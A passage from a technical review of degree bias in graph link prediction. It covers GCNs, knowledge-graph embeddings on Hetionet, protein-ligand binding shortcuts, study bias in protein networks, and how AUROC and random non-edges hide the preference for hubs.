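- It gave scores that were too low for many pairs with low degrees or dissimilar features.
- It did poorly on pairs that the GCN scored very high, perhaps because the network relies more on features once degrees are large.

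Degree is thus a poorer guide for sparsely connected nodes, where there is little of it to go on.

Models that used a small neural network instead of the dot product followed the degree formula less closely, with correlations ranging from 0.37 on the CiteSeer citation network to 0.83 on Cora. They also had a higher AUROC on every network than the four-layer models with dot products. A flexible scoring function can evidently learn to offset some of the effect of vector length.

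A GCN can also use random-walk normalisation, which averages over neighbours by dividing by the receiving node's degree alone. For this version the theory predicts the same score for every pair in a group, whatever their degrees. As predicted, the trained networks did not give higher scores to nodes of higher degree, but the theory predicted the scores themselves poorly. Its error bound grows with the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest degrees in the network. If degrees range from one for a new user to 10,000 for a celebrity, that factor is 100.

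The plain average was also less accurate on the three networks where Subramonian and colleagues compared the two versions. Its AUROC was 0.58 versus 0.75 on a network of basketball players who follow each other on Twitter, 0.88 versus 0.91 on a network of bank clients with similar accounts, and 0.76 versus 0.78 on a citation network.

These results don't measure systematic bias, because they compare scores with a formula, not with a reference mix of real edges. In a network that forms edges at random given the degrees, the chance of an edge is proportional to k(x)k(y), so a score that rises with degree ranks pairs correctly. But choosing the top-ranked pairs would still predict too many hub edges. Subramonian and colleagues are concerned with the social effects. If women in a field have fewer connections than men, such a GCN will score them lower as possible collaborators. The paper proposes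 a fairness measure for this within-group gap.

### Training adds to vector length

According to the theorem, the effect of degree comes from the network's weights. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Augmented Graph AutoEncoders for Link Prediction*, found another cause in the training objective. They studied graph autoencoders, which also build vectors with a graph neural network and score pairs by dot product. Training rewards a high score for every observed edge, so a node with 50 edges appears in 50 terms of the objective, while a node with one edge appears in only one.

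When two vectors point in similar directions, the easy way to raise their dot product is to make them longer. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8 and both have length 1, the model gives the edge a probability of 69%. Doubling both lengths raises the probability to 96%. On the citation networks Cora, CiteSeer and CoraFull, nodes with higher degrees got longer vectors.

Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by lengthening the vectors of low-degree nodes. They added training examples that pair such a node with itself, which lengthens its vector because a vector's dot product with itself is its squared length. With a threshold of three, for instance, a node with one edge gets two extra examples. Hits@20 rose from 59.3% to 70.6% on Cora and from 60.6% to 78.8% on CiteSeer. It rose less on larger networks, from 37.0% to 40.9% on PubMed and from 27.7% to 29.3% on CoraFull. A different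 autoencoder that already treated nodes of different degree more evenly gained less than one percentage point on Cora. These results fit the idea that short vectors were hurting predictions for low-degree nodes.

The choice of negative samples also affects the preference for well-connected nodes. In the network of hubs and ordinary nodes, 75% of the edges include a hub but only 19% of random non-edges do, so a model can separate the two fairly well by degree alone. *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* reports that models rely on degree less when they are trained with negative samples corrected for it. Degree can be a strong signal. In *Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs* (2026), a study of links between dark-web sites, the AUROC of preferential attachment fell from 0.976 to 0.550 once edges and non-edges had similar degrees.

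### Whether predictions are better for hubs

A method that predicts too many edges to hubs is not necessarily more accurate for hubs. The evidence on accuracy is mixed, partly because researchers measure it in different ways.

Wang and Derr, in *Degree-Related Bias in Link Prediction*, compared five recommendation models on data from the location-sharing service Gowalla. They ranked all possible partners for each node separately and looked at the top 20. Nodes with higher degree had lower Recall@20, the share of a node's real new edges found among those 20. They had higher NDCG@20, which counts correct predictions and gives more weight to those near the top.

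Wang and Derr explain the disagreement between the measures by calculating how well random guessing would score. Suppose a node has d new edges in a network of n nodes, and a predictor picks K partners at random. The expected number of correct picks is Kd/n. Recall is the number of correct picks divided by d, so its expected value is K/n for every node. Precision is the same number divided by K, so its expected value is d/n, which rises with d. In a network of 10,000 nodes, a node with 40 new edges would have an expected precision of 0.4% and a node with two would have 0.02%, even though the picks are random for both. NDCG rises with d in the same way. Wang and Derr conclude that recall is the only unbiased measure of the four they studied, and that low-degree nodes tend to get better predictions.

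However, recall is neutral only for random guessing. Even a perfect predictor can't exceed a recall@20 of 0.2 for a node with 100 new edges, though it reaches 1 for a node with ten. This ceiling may explain some of the fall in recall on Gowalla.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) offer firmer evidence in *A Topological Perspective on Demystifying GNN-Based Link Prediction Performance*. On the co-authorship network ogbl-collab, accuracy in the top ten fell as degree rose on every measure they used, including precision. Chance alone would raise precision with degree, and the ceiling on recall doesn't affect precision, so neither can explain its fall. On the citation network ogbl-citation2, accuracy first rose with degree and then fell. On both networks, nodes with very few edges did better than the rest at every cut-off from one to ten edges, although researchers often expect them to do worst.

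They argue that degree is the wrong property to look at, and propose topological concentration instead. This is the average overlap between a node's surroundings and those of its neighbours, with less weight on nodes farther away. On the seven-node graph, A and D both have degree 2. A's neighbours, H and B, have an edge between them, so their surroundings overlap with A's. D's neighbours, H and E, have no edge between them, so their surroundings don't overlap with D's if only direct neighbours count. A graph neural network would predict A's edges more easily, because the vectors at both ends are computed partly from the same nodes.

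Across Wang and colleagues' datasets, concentration correlated 82% more strongly with accuracy than degree did. Concentration also helps to explain why accuracy rises and then falls with degree, because it tends to increase as a node gains its first four or so edges and to decrease beyond about five. They also found that a node's newest neighbours have less contact with its existing ones, which makes new edges harder to predict than the training edges suggest. Raising concentration by giving some edges more weight improved accuracy, but they caution that the relationship may not be causal.

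Arduini, Noci and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Learning for Debiasing Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, also found better predictions for low-degree nodes, using node2vec on the AstroPh co-authorship network. They suggest that because every node starts the same number of walks, the walks cover a small neighbourhood more fully than a large one. Another possible explanation is that the classifier favoured hubs and so accepted many false pairs that include one. This would lower its accuracy for hubs while giving them too many predicted edges.

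In contrast, Liu and colleagues found lower accuracy for low-degree nodes. Their ranking method probably explains part of the difference. Hits@20 compares every hidden edge with the same set of non-edges, so an edge between two nodes with short vectors has to score higher than non-edges between nodes with long ones. When each node has its own ranking, that node's vector is part of every score, so its length does not affect the order. A GCN that follows the formula above would therefore put low-degree nodes at a disadvantage in a single list for the whole network, but not low-degree users in their own lists on a social platform. The networks also differ. Liu and colleagues used citation networks with average degrees between 2.7 and 6.4, in which some nodes have no edges in the training data.

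### Edges left in the training graph

Some of the harm to low-degree nodes comes from a training mistake. A graph neural network uses edges both to pass information between nodes and as examples of what to predict. If the edge between x and y does both at once, the vector of x already contains information from y that came through the edge the model is learning to predict. The model can then learn to detect edges it has been shown, but a new pair has no edge to detect.

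Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Pitfalls in Link Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, showed that this matters most for nodes with few edges. Removing one edge cuts a node of degree 1 off from its only neighbour, but removes just 1% of the connections of a node of degree 100. They also proved, for an untrained network and under simplifying assumptions, that removing an edge changes other nodes' influence on a low-degree node more than on a high-degree one.

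Their remedy, SpotTarget, removes an edge from the graph while the model is learning to predict it, but only if at least one endpoint has a low degree. It keeps the other edges because training handles edges in batches, and removing a whole batch can break up the graph that the model uses to make predictions. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the GraphSAGE model on ogbl-citation2, multiplied by 100. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the real edge among non-edges.

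| Lower degree of the two endpoints | All edges left in | Low-degree edges removed | All edges in the batch removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 | 51.5 | 48.6 |
| 2 | 47.0 | 61.5 | 60.1 |
| Under 5 | 69.5 | 73.9 | 73.9 |
| Under 10 | 78.8 | 79.3 | 79.2 |
| Any | 82.1 | 82.2 | 81.5 |

Accuracy nearly doubled for edges with an endpoint of degree 1, but overall accuracy rose by only 0.1 points, so a researcher who looked only at the overall figure would have missed the problem.

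In a sparse network the damage is widespread. Zhu and colleagues used a network of Amazon search queries and matching products, where the average degree is 1.4. Removing the edges raised GraphSAGE's score from 4.4 to 65.9 and a GCN's from 17.1 to 69.7. Removing them doesn't always help on denser networks, and on ogbl-collab it lowered the GCN's score from 43.0 to 39.6.

The mistake probably also affects which edges a model predicts too often. A model that has learned to depend on seeing an edge will tend to score the new edges of sparsely connected nodes too low, because these nodes' vectors change most when the edge is missing. Pairs of well-connected nodes would then rank highest. Zhu and colleagues measured only accuracy, so this remains a conjecture.

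The same mistake at test time inflates the results. When Zhu and colleagues left the test edges in the graph, the model SEAL found 99.9% of them on ogbl-collab, compared with 55% to 58% when the edges were removed. They note that popular software made such errors easy. At the time, PyTorch Geometric, a widely used library, had no option to exclude these edges during batch training, and the official examples for another library, DGL, had omitted that step for four years.

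## Hub predictions in knowledge graphs and biology

Unlike the networks discussed so far, a knowledge graph has many kinds of edge. Each edge records a fact with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "aspirin, treats, headache". A predictor finds candidates for missing facts by answering queries with one part left blank. Sardina, Kelleher and O'Sullivan (2024), in *A Survey on Knowledge Graph Structure and Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, give the example "Frodo, is from, ?" for a graph about *The Lord of the Rings*. The predictor scores every entity in the graph as a possible answer and ranks them.

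TransE, an early method that still does well when carefully tuned, learns one vector for each entity and one for each relation. It scores a fact by how close the subject's vector h plus the relation's vector r comes to the object's vector t:

score = −‖h + r − t‖

If Frodo is at (1, 2) and "is from" is the step (3, 0), the best answer is the entity nearest to (4, 2). The Shire at (4, 1) scores −1, and Mordor at (0, 2) scores −4.

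The subject and relation are the same for every candidate answer, so only differences between the candidates can affect their ranking. If the scores favour well-connected candidates, the same entities will rank near the top for every question.

### The same genes for every disease

In *Implications of Topological Imbalance for Representation Learning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, Bonner, Kirik and colleagues (2021) found this pattern in Hetionet, a public graph with about 47,000 entities (genes, diseases, drugs and others) and 2.2 million edges of 24 types. They trained TransE on the graph and used it to rank genes by how likely they were to be associated with each of the graph's 137 diseases. Drug researchers use such rankings to choose targets, the molecules a new drug should act on. In one earlier project, experts reviewed the top 600 genes predicted for rheumatoid arthritis and kept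 55 for experiments.

For all 137 diseases, genes with more edges tended to score higher. The same pattern appeared in four other models, though more weakly in one, and in two other biomedical graphs. When Bonner and colleagues tested the model on hidden associations, the correct gene ranked 301st on average if it had more than 1,000 edges and 4,354th if it had fewer than 200.

The clearest case is UBC, a gene that codes for ubiquitin, which cells use to mark proteins for breakdown. It has over 9,000 edges in Hetionet, nearly ten times as many as any other gene, but only one of them connects it to a disease. In another graph, OpenBioLink, it has 5,937 edges and ranks sixth among genes by number of edges.

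| Disease | Rank of UBC in Hetionet | Rank of UBC in OpenBioLink |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 60 | 232 |
| Melanoma | 82 | 1,061 |
| Parkinson's disease | 59 | 1,599 |
| Fuchs endothelial dystrophy | 23 | 3,329 |
| Fallopian tube cancer | 52 | 2,117 |

UBC ranked in the top 100 for every disease in Hetionet, so it took up 1% of the places in those lists. Only one of Hetionet's gene-disease associations involves UBC, and the five diseases in the table together have more than 1,000. UBC therefore accounts for less than 0.1% of the recorded associations, and the predictor over-produced it more than tenfold.

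A correlation between degree and score doesn't prove bias, because well-connected genes may really be involved in more diseases. Bonner and colleagues therefore changed the graph and retrained the model. The gene TRG had a single edge and was the least likely candidate for both breast cancer and Fuchs endothelial dystrophy. Adding random edges moved it among the most likely. They also replaced UBC's partners with random entities of the same types, and its rank improved slightly for all four diseases they tested. In this graph, the number of partners a gene had affected its rank more than which partners they were.

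### Popularity within one relation

An entity can be common in one relation and rare in another. For example, a country may be the object of thousands of "nationality" facts and hardly any "filming location" facts. *Toward Degree Bias in Embedding-Based Knowledge Graph Completion* (Shomer, Jin and colleagues, 2023) investigates which kind of degree affects accuracy most.

The study tested two models, TuckER and ConvE, on FB15K-237, a collection of general facts with 14,541 entities, 237 relations and about 272,000 training facts. It grouped the test facts by several kinds of degree in the training data and computed the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) for each group. The answer's degree mattered much more than the subject's. MRR rose sharply with the number of training facts in which the answer was the object, but had no such steady relationship with the number in which the answer was the subject.

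Shomer and colleagues then split the answer's count as an object into two parts:

- tail-relation degree, the number of training facts with this object and the same relation as the query
- the number of training facts with this object and any other relation

Accuracy depended mainly on the answer's tail-relation degree, which is the number of facts in which it is the object of the queried relation. For example, Germany is the object of "has country" only once, for Europe, so a model has little to learn from when the query is "Europe, has country, ?". Among answers with a similar tail-relation degree, the number of facts they had with other relations made little difference.

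A model could produce this result by learning the usual answers to each relation. If ten entities account for 60% of a relation's facts, a predictor that lists those ten for every subject will have the correct answer in its top ten about 60% of the time. It will look accurate without using the subject, and it will never find a rare answer.

The Hetionet results don't quite fit this account. UBC ranked high for diseases even though almost all of its edges were to other genes, and removing a top-ranked gene's edges to diseases had little effect on its rank. However, one study measured accuracy and the other measured scores, and they used different models. TransE may carry popularity from one relation to another more easily because it uses the same entity vector for every relation and only shifts it.

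More recent work suggests that models differ in how much they depend on popular answers. Moon, Kang and Ko (2026), in *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion*, tested six models on six graphs with a version of MRR that gives more weight to facts about rare entities and rare combinations of entity and relation. On FB15K-237, TuckER had the highest ordinary MRR, at 0.353, while pLogicNet, which learns logical rules, scored 0.324. With the strongest weighting, pLogicNet scored higher than TuckER, at 0.110 compared with 0.098.

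The weighting mattered much less on a graph of family relationships, where the best-connected entity has 94 facts, compared with 7,614 in FB15K-237. TuckER stayed in first place, and its score fell only from 0.978 to 0.903. The effect of popularity therefore depends on the graph as well as the model.

### A separate term for popularity

Some models learn popularity as a separate number for each entity. Paliwal, Brayne and colleagues (2022), in *Pseudo-Riemannian Embedding Models for Multi-Relational Graph Representations*, score a fact as

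log-odds = fit(subject, relation, object) + b(subject) + b(object) + c(relation)

The fit depends on the positions of the two entities in a geometric space. The b terms are learned biases for the entities, and c is a bias for the relation. Within one query, b(subject) and c(relation) are the same for every candidate, so the candidates are ranked by the fit plus b(object).

Suppose gene A's fit alone would give it a probability of 20%, and gene B's would give it 50%. If A has a bias of +2 and B has a bias of −1, their probabilities become 65% and 27%, so the popular gene, A, ranks above B despite its worse fit.

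Paliwal and colleagues trained the model on part of Hetionet, with four relations and 12,733 entities. The bias terms correlated with degree at r = 0.69, while the fit hardly correlated with it (r = −0.05), so the model had separated most of the effect of degree from the rest of the score. Multiplying the bias by a chosen factor after training could therefore adjust the influence of degree. The average degree of the top-ranked gene across the test diseases changed with the factor. The table shows how the top ten genes for breast cancer changed.

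| Factor | Top five genes | Researchers' assessment of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | TNF, TP53, PTGS2, IL6, MMP9 | Many general cancer genes, one irrelevant gene |
| 1 (the original model) | COL7A1, RAD51, SYNJ2, SLC39A7, MRE11 | Six with an established link to breast cancer, one irrelevant |
| −25 | DTX3, MRPS23, RPS6KB2, ABRAXAS1, CDA | Five little-studied genes of interest, two irrelevant |

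A factor of 0 would remove the bias term. A negative factor favours genes with few edges, which Paliwal and colleagues describe as giving up some accuracy for novelty. The evidence covers only one disease and rests on the researchers' judgement of the genes, not on laboratory tests.

The original model's list also contained fewer general-purpose genes than Bonner and colleagues' results might suggest, probably in part because of the choice of graph. The four relations don't include interactions between genes, so UBC, for example, is not a hub in this version of Hetionet.

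### Binding records as a shortcut

A predictor can rely on the records about an entity even when it has detailed information about the entity itself. Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Improving the generalizability of protein-ligand binding predictions with AI-Bind* for models that predict whether a protein binds to a ligand, a smaller molecule such as a drug. One of these models, DeepPurpose, is a deep learning system that takes the ligand's chemical structure and the protein's amino acid sequence as input.

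DeepPurpose's training data covered 10,416 ligands and 1,391 proteins, with records of both binding and non-binding pairs. But 92% of the ligands had only binding records or only non-binding records. A model can do well on such data by learning that some molecules always bind and others never do. Chatterjee and colleagues found that the share of a protein's records that showed binding had a rank correlation of 0.94 with DeepPurpose's predictions.

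They then built a baseline that uses only the numbers of binding and non-binding records for each protein and ligand, not their structure. The table gives the AUROC of the two.

| Test pairs | DeepPurpose | Record counts only |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Both the protein and the ligand in the training data | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| New protein, known ligand | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Both new | 0.61 | 0.50 |

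When the protein and the compound are both new, the baseline has no records to use and can only guess. DeepPurpose did little better. Chatterjee and colleagues also randomly shuffled the chemical structures and protein sequences in the training data, and DeepPurpose's overall AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.84.

The shortcut depends on the share of records that are positive, not the total number of records. A protein with 95 negative records out of 100 would get low predictions despite being well studied. In practice, the hubs had mostly positive records, because proteins and ligands with more records tended to bind more strongly.

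AI-Bind, their own method, makes this shortcut less useful. It adds non-binding examples, taken from pairs seven steps apart in the network of known binding pairs, so that every protein and ligand has both binding and non-binding examples. Before training on binding data, it also learns about structure from much larger collections, with 19.9 million compounds and 546,790 proteins. On pairs where both the protein and the ligand were new, its AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.65 for DeepPurpose trained on the same balanced data. The test may be somewhat easy, since some of its non-binding pairs also came from distant parts of the network.

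### How far degree alone can go

A degree-only baseline is useful for any biomedical network. In *The probability of edge existence due to node degree*, Zietz, Himmelstein and colleagues (2024) built one by repeatedly swapping edges. Each swap replaces two random edges, a–b and c–d, with a–d and c–b. Every node keeps its degree, but enough swaps randomize which nodes are connected. The share of shuffled networks in which two nodes are connected gives the probability of that edge based on degree alone.

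Shuffling takes a lot of computation, so they also give an approximation. For nodes with degrees u and v in a network of m edges,

probability ≈ uv / √((uv)² + (m − u − v + 1)²)

In a network of 1,000 edges between drugs and diseases, a drug with 50 edges and a disease with 20 would have a 73% chance of being linked. For a drug with five edges and a disease with two, the chance would be 1%.

Degree is especially important in networks that link two kinds of node, as *Drug-disease networks and drug repurposing* (2025) helps to explain. In a drug-disease network, a drug's neighbours are all diseases and a disease's neighbours are all drugs, so the two never share a neighbour. The usual scores based on shared neighbours don't apply, but the product of the drug's and the disease's degrees still does.

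Zietz and colleagues split Hetionet by edge type and used the 20 networks with at least 2,000 edges. They hid 30% of the edges and predicted the hidden ones from node degree alone, with an AUROC above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 networks. A complex model with the same AUROC on one of those 14 networks may therefore have learned nothing about the particular drugs, genes or diseases.

Tests on *KG-bench* (2026), a benchmark for drug repurposing (finding new uses for existing drugs), show that models vary in how much they use degree. The average degree was 58.2 for nodes in the benchmark's real edges and 14.7 for nodes in its non-edges. A GCN with no information about the nodes reached an AUROC of 0.82, because its weights depend on degree. A graph attention network, which learns its own weights for neighbours, scored 0.245 without varied node features. This was far below chance, because the network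 had learned to favour low-degree nodes. GraphSAGE and a transformer model did no better than guessing.

A model can also find edges that ranking by degree mostly misses. *NovelHTI* (2026) predicts which proteins a medicinal herb acts on. Its model found more than 75% of the true targets that had fewer than ten connections, while ranking proteins by degree found only about 5%. These figures come from the model's developers, and an independent test would be more convincing.

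### Why much-studied genes have more edges

Using degree is more of a problem because a gene's degree in a database depends on how often scientists have tested it as well as on its biology. Suppose two genes each have 100 real partners. Scientists have studied one closely and recorded 80 of its partners, but have found only ten for the other. A predictor that relies on degree will direct researchers to the first gene, which has 20 partners left to find, rather than the second, which has 90.

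Zietz and colleagues tested whether degree in one kind of data predicts edges in another. They calculated the edge probabilities from a protein network that draws on the published literature, then used them to predict the edges in a network from systematic screens, which test large numbers of proteins without selecting those of particular interest. The AUROC was about 0.5, no better than guessing. For networks of genes and the proteins that control them, it was 0.59. For comparison, they used co-authorships from before 2018 to predict later ones. The networks from the two periods had similar degrees and complete records, and the AUROC was 0.75.

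Study bias can even create apparent hubs in a network that has none. In *Emergence of power law distributions in protein-protein interaction networks through study bias*, Blumenthal, Lucchetta and colleagues (2024) combined data from 41,862 studies of human proteins. In many such experiments, researchers choose a "bait" protein and look for others that bind to it. The number of times a protein had served as bait correlated with its degree at r = 0.57.

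They then simulated experiments on a network of 16,777 proteins in which no two proteins interact. Each protein served as bait as often as in the real data, and each test had a 1 in 1,700 chance of a false positive. A protein used as bait once would get about ten false partners, and one used 100 times would get about 960. The resulting network had a few hubs and many proteins with few edges, a pattern that biologists often attribute to evolution. The simulation shows that the existence of real hubs can't be inferred from the shape of the degree distribution, but it doesn't show that real hubs are false.

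The choice of what to study also depends on earlier findings. *Dynamics of the discovery process of protein-protein interactions from low content studies* (2015) traced discoveries over time in mammals and yeast. Its results fit a process in which much-studied proteins are more likely to be studied further, and one discovery leads to others nearby in the network. Experimental methods also introduce bias. According to *Correcting for the study bias associated with protein–protein interaction measurements* (2015), one common technique tends to detect interactions between proteins that are abundant in the cell.

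### Telling real hubs from well-studied ones

Some hubs reflect real biological importance. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* (2026) gives the examples of p53 and AKT, two proteins central to whether cells survive, and describes the risk of models using degree as a shortcut as plausible but not universal. *MSAT* (2026), a model of adverse reactions to Chinese medicines, is a counterexample because the medicines with the most connections were harder to predict than those with few.

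The usual test on hidden edges can't distinguish real hubs from well-studied ones, because the hidden edges come from the same records as the training data. Testing on edges recorded later has the same problem if scientists keep studying the same genes.

Systematic screens are better evidence, since they give most proteins a similar chance of being found to interact. Blumenthal and colleagues compared the 50 proteins with the highest degrees in the combined data with the top 50 after each of three corrections:

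- counting only interactions that others found when they used a different protein as bait
- dividing each protein's degree by the number of times it had served as bait
- using only HuRI, a screen that covers nearly all human proteins

The uncorrected hubs were strongly associated with disease, especially cancer. After the second and third corrections, this association disappeared. After the first correction, the hubs included many chaperones, which help other proteins fold. Most human proteins need help folding, so chaperones are plausible real hubs. But the three corrections gave different lists of hubs, and Blumenthal and colleagues conclude that there is still no reliable way to separate study bias from biology.

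It is easier to test whether a model uses anything besides degree. The review recommends testing on new entities, comparing with a degree-only baseline, choosing non-edges whose nodes have degrees similar to those of real edges, and shuffling the network while keeping every node's degree. If the predictions are just as good after shuffling, the model has not learned from the specific connections. Its predictions may still be right, since a real hub may well have more undiscovered partners than other proteins.

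Even a correct prediction about a real hub may be of little use. Ubiquitin does interact with many proteins, and the gene UBC may play some part in many diseases. But Bonner and colleagues point out that such a gene is a poor drug target, because interfering with it would disrupt vital processes throughout the cell.

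## Why accuracy scores hide the bias

Researchers usually choose between link predictors by their accuracy. Accuracy scores depend on where the real edges rank, not on which types of pair rank around them, so an accurate predictor can still predict too many edges of some types and too few of others. A second problem is that the usual tests compare real edges with non-edges that a model can often reject by degree or distance alone.

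### Equal accuracy, different mixes

Suppose 1,000 new edges appear, half of them inside communities. Two predictors each predict 1,000 edges, and the same 600 are correct in both lists, 300 of them inside communities. The first predictor's 400 wrong predictions are all inside communities, and the second's are all between communities. Both have a precision of 60%, but pairs inside communities make up 70% of the first list and 30% of the second.

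The two predictors also tie on AUROC, average precision, Hits@k and mean reciprocal rank (MRR) if the real edges hold the same positions in both lists, because these measures depend only on the ranks of the real edges. Swapping two real edges or two non-edges changes none of the scores, even if the two are of different types.

Reporting more measures may add no information. Bi, Jiao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Inconsistency among evaluation metrics in link prediction* that seven common measures, including precision, recall and the F1 score, always rank methods in the same order when the number of predictions k is fixed. If h of the k predictions are right and there are M real edges, then k − h predictions are wrong and M − h edges are missed. All seven measures rise with h, so together they show only how many of a method's predictions were right.

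### One real edge in 5,000 pairs

A network of 10,000 nodes has about 50 million pairs of nodes. Suppose that 10,000 of these pairs are real edges. A predictor that finds 90% of the real edges and wrongly picks only 1% of the non-edges still has a precision of 1.8%, because it makes 9,000 right predictions and about 500,000 wrong ones.

The predictor's AUROC is about 0.945, even if the predicted pairs are in random order among themselves, and so are the rest. Cutting the false predictions barely changes that score.

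| Share of non-edges predicted | False predictions | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500,000 | 1.8% | 0.945 |
| 0.1% | 50,000 | 15% | 0.950 |
| 0.018% | 9,000 | 50% | 0.950 |

Precision rises 28-fold from the first row to the last, and AUROC rises by about 0.005.

The errors that create systematic bias are at the top of the list, where AUROC is least sensitive. Suppose the predictor moves 1,000 hub pairs, none of them real edges, to the top of its ranking. Each real edge loses at most 1,000 more of its 50 million comparisons, so AUROC falls by at most 0.00002. But precision@1,000 is now zero, and fraction@1,000 for hub pairs is 1.

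Precision doesn't help if the test sample is balanced. With 10,000 real edges and only 10,000 non-edges, the predictor in the first row would make 100 false predictions and have a precision of 99%. Kalyani and colleagues suggest that researchers rarely use measures such as precision@k because the results change with the share of real edges in the sample. AUROC doesn't change with that share, which helps to explain its popularity.

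The same disagreement appears in benchmark results. Li, Shomer and colleagues tuned and tested many methods under identical conditions in *Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction*. The table gives some of their results, in percent, for the citation network Pubmed and the protein network ogbl-ppa.

| Method | Pubmed AUROC | Pubmed MRR | ogbl-ppa AUROC | ogbl-ppa Hits@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
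| Common neighbours | 63.9 | 14.0 | 97.2 | 27.7 |
| Adamic-Adar | 63.9 | 16.7 | 97.2 | 32.5 |
| Shortest path | 74.6 | 7.2 | 99.1 | 0 |
| Node features only | 98.3 | 16.5 | 90.2 | 0.5 |
| GCN | 98.7 | 19.9 | 99.8 | 29.6 |
| NCN | 99.0 | 35.7 | 99.95 | 62.6 |

Shortest path scores a pair by distance alone. On ogbl-ppa it reaches an AUROC of 99.1% but ranks no real edge above the hundredth-highest non-edge. This is probably because at least 100 of the sampled non-edges are at distance two. No unconnected pair can be closer, so no real edge can score higher. AUROC is still high because most random non-edges are farther apart.

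On Pubmed, a model that uses only node features scores 34 points higher than Adamic-Adar on AUROC but about the same on MRR. Ties explain Adamic-Adar's low AUROC. The 28% of Pubmed's hidden edges that seem to have a shared neighbour score higher than nearly every non-edge, and the other 72% tie with nearly all of them at zero. That gives an AUROC of 0.28 + 0.72/2 = 0.64, almost exactly the measured value. Common neighbours has the same AUROC for the same reason, although its ranking at the top of the list is worse.

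Differences between neighbouring rows may not be reliable. Li and colleagues trained each learned model ten times, and on the small citation networks a single model's MRR often varied by several points between runs.

### How much degree alone can score

A test on hidden edges samples real edges and non-edges differently. It picks real edges at random, so a node with 50 edges is 50 times as likely to appear as a node with one. It picks non-edges by choosing two nodes at random, which gives every node nearly the same chance. The real edges therefore have better-connected endpoints on average, and a model can separate the two groups by degree.

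Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues calculated the size of this effect in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*. They assume that degrees follow a log-normal distribution, so the logarithm of the degree is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They score each pair of nodes by preferential attachment, which is the product of the two nodes' degrees.

1. A random node's log-degree has mean μ and standard deviation σ.
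2. The end of a random edge lands on a node with probability proportional to its degree. Weighting a log-normal distribution by degree raises the mean of the log-degree to μ + σ² and leaves the standard deviation unchanged.
3. If the two ends of an edge are independent, the log of the score has mean 2μ + 2σ² for a real edge and 2μ for a non-edge. The variance is 2σ² in both cases.
4. The difference between a random real edge and a random non-edge is then normal, with mean 2σ² and standard deviation 2σ. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive.

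The paper leaves the answer as an integral, but it simplifies to

AUROC = Φ(σ)

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The mean degree drops out, so only the inequality between nodes matters. The middle column below shows how unequal the degrees are for each σ.

| σ | Edge ends that belong to the top 10% of nodes | AUROC of the degree product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 0.69 |
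| 1 | 39% | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 59% | 0.93 |
| 2 | 76% | 0.98 |

The independence in step 3 doesn't hold everywhere. The degree product scored below 0.5 in the power grid, where hubs seldom link to each other, but it does very well in many networks. The web page *degree bias in link prediction* lists AUROC values of 0.94 for a citation network covering all of science, 0.91 for US patent citations, 0.93 for a protein network and 0.99 for a drug interaction network. On networks with very unequal degrees, the degree product outperformed BUDDY, a specialised graph neural network. Taken at face value, the 0.94 for scientific citations would mean that we could predict citations well from the popularity of papers without knowing what they are about.

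In the earlier network of 1,000 hubs and 9,000 ordinary nodes, the degree product gets most of its AUROC from easy comparisons. Three quarters of the edges include a hub, while 81% of random non-edges don't, so 61% of comparisons pair an edge that includes a hub with a non-edge that doesn't. The degree product always scores the edge higher in these comparisons, which contribute 0.61 of its total AUROC of 0.80, or about three quarters. According to the web page, easy comparisons of this kind account for over 70% of the AUROC in real networks with very unequal degrees.

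### Twenty-six methods, tested twice

Aiyappa and colleagues propose a correction that changes only how the non-edges are chosen. They make a list in which each node appears as many times as it has edges, and draw two nodes from it. If no edge joins the two nodes, the pair is used as a non-edge in the test. Non-edges then have the same spread of degrees as real edges, and step 3 gives the same mean for both groups, so the degree product should score about 0.5.

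The 2024 preprint compared 26 methods on 90 networks under both tests. With random non-edges, the degree product had an average AUROC of 0.83 and ranked 13th among methods that included modern graph neural networks. With degree-matched non-edges, it averaged 0.54 and came last, while the GCN rose from 14th to second. The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025 has the same conclusion, and its web page gives totals of 27 models and 95 networks.

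To see which ranking is better, Aiyappa and colleagues compared both tests with a task closer to practice, in which a method recommends a fixed number of partners for each node, as a social platform does. On about 70% of the networks, over 60% of the models at the top of the standard test were not among the best at recommending. The researchers compared whole rankings using rank-biased overlap, which measures how similar two ranked lists are and gives more weight to the top. The degree-matched ranking was closer to the recommendation ranking on more of the networks than the standard ranking was.

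This is good evidence that the standard test misleads people who build recommenders. The evidence is weaker for other uses, such as ranking all the untested protein pairs in a cell, where the best-connected proteins compete for places in one list.

The choice of non-edges also matters in training. When Aiyappa and colleagues trained graph neural networks with degree-matched non-edges, the resulting vectors made community detection more accurate for every architecture they tested.

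### Non-edges that are harder to reject

Random non-edges also differ from real edges in distance. In the earlier example with 1,000 near pairs and 200,000 far pairs, a score based only on distance has an AUROC of 0.80. Yet it ranks pairs at random within each group and places no far pairs in its top 500.

Kalyani and colleagues deal with this by testing distance two and distance three separately, so that a real edge competes only with non-edges at its own distance. They also vary the share of real edges in the sample and measure accuracy among the top-ranked predictions. They tested 58 methods on 24 networks this way, including several ways of turning DeepWalk, node2vec and GraphSAGE vectors into predictions. The distance score from the example would get 0.5 at each distance, because it gives every pair at that distance the same score.

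Scoring pairs at each distance separately makes accuracy scores less misleading, but it also stops them from showing distance bias. Near pairs are never ranked against far pairs, so a predictor that puts every near pair ahead of every far pair gets the same scores as one that mixes them correctly, provided both order the pairs within each distance the same way.

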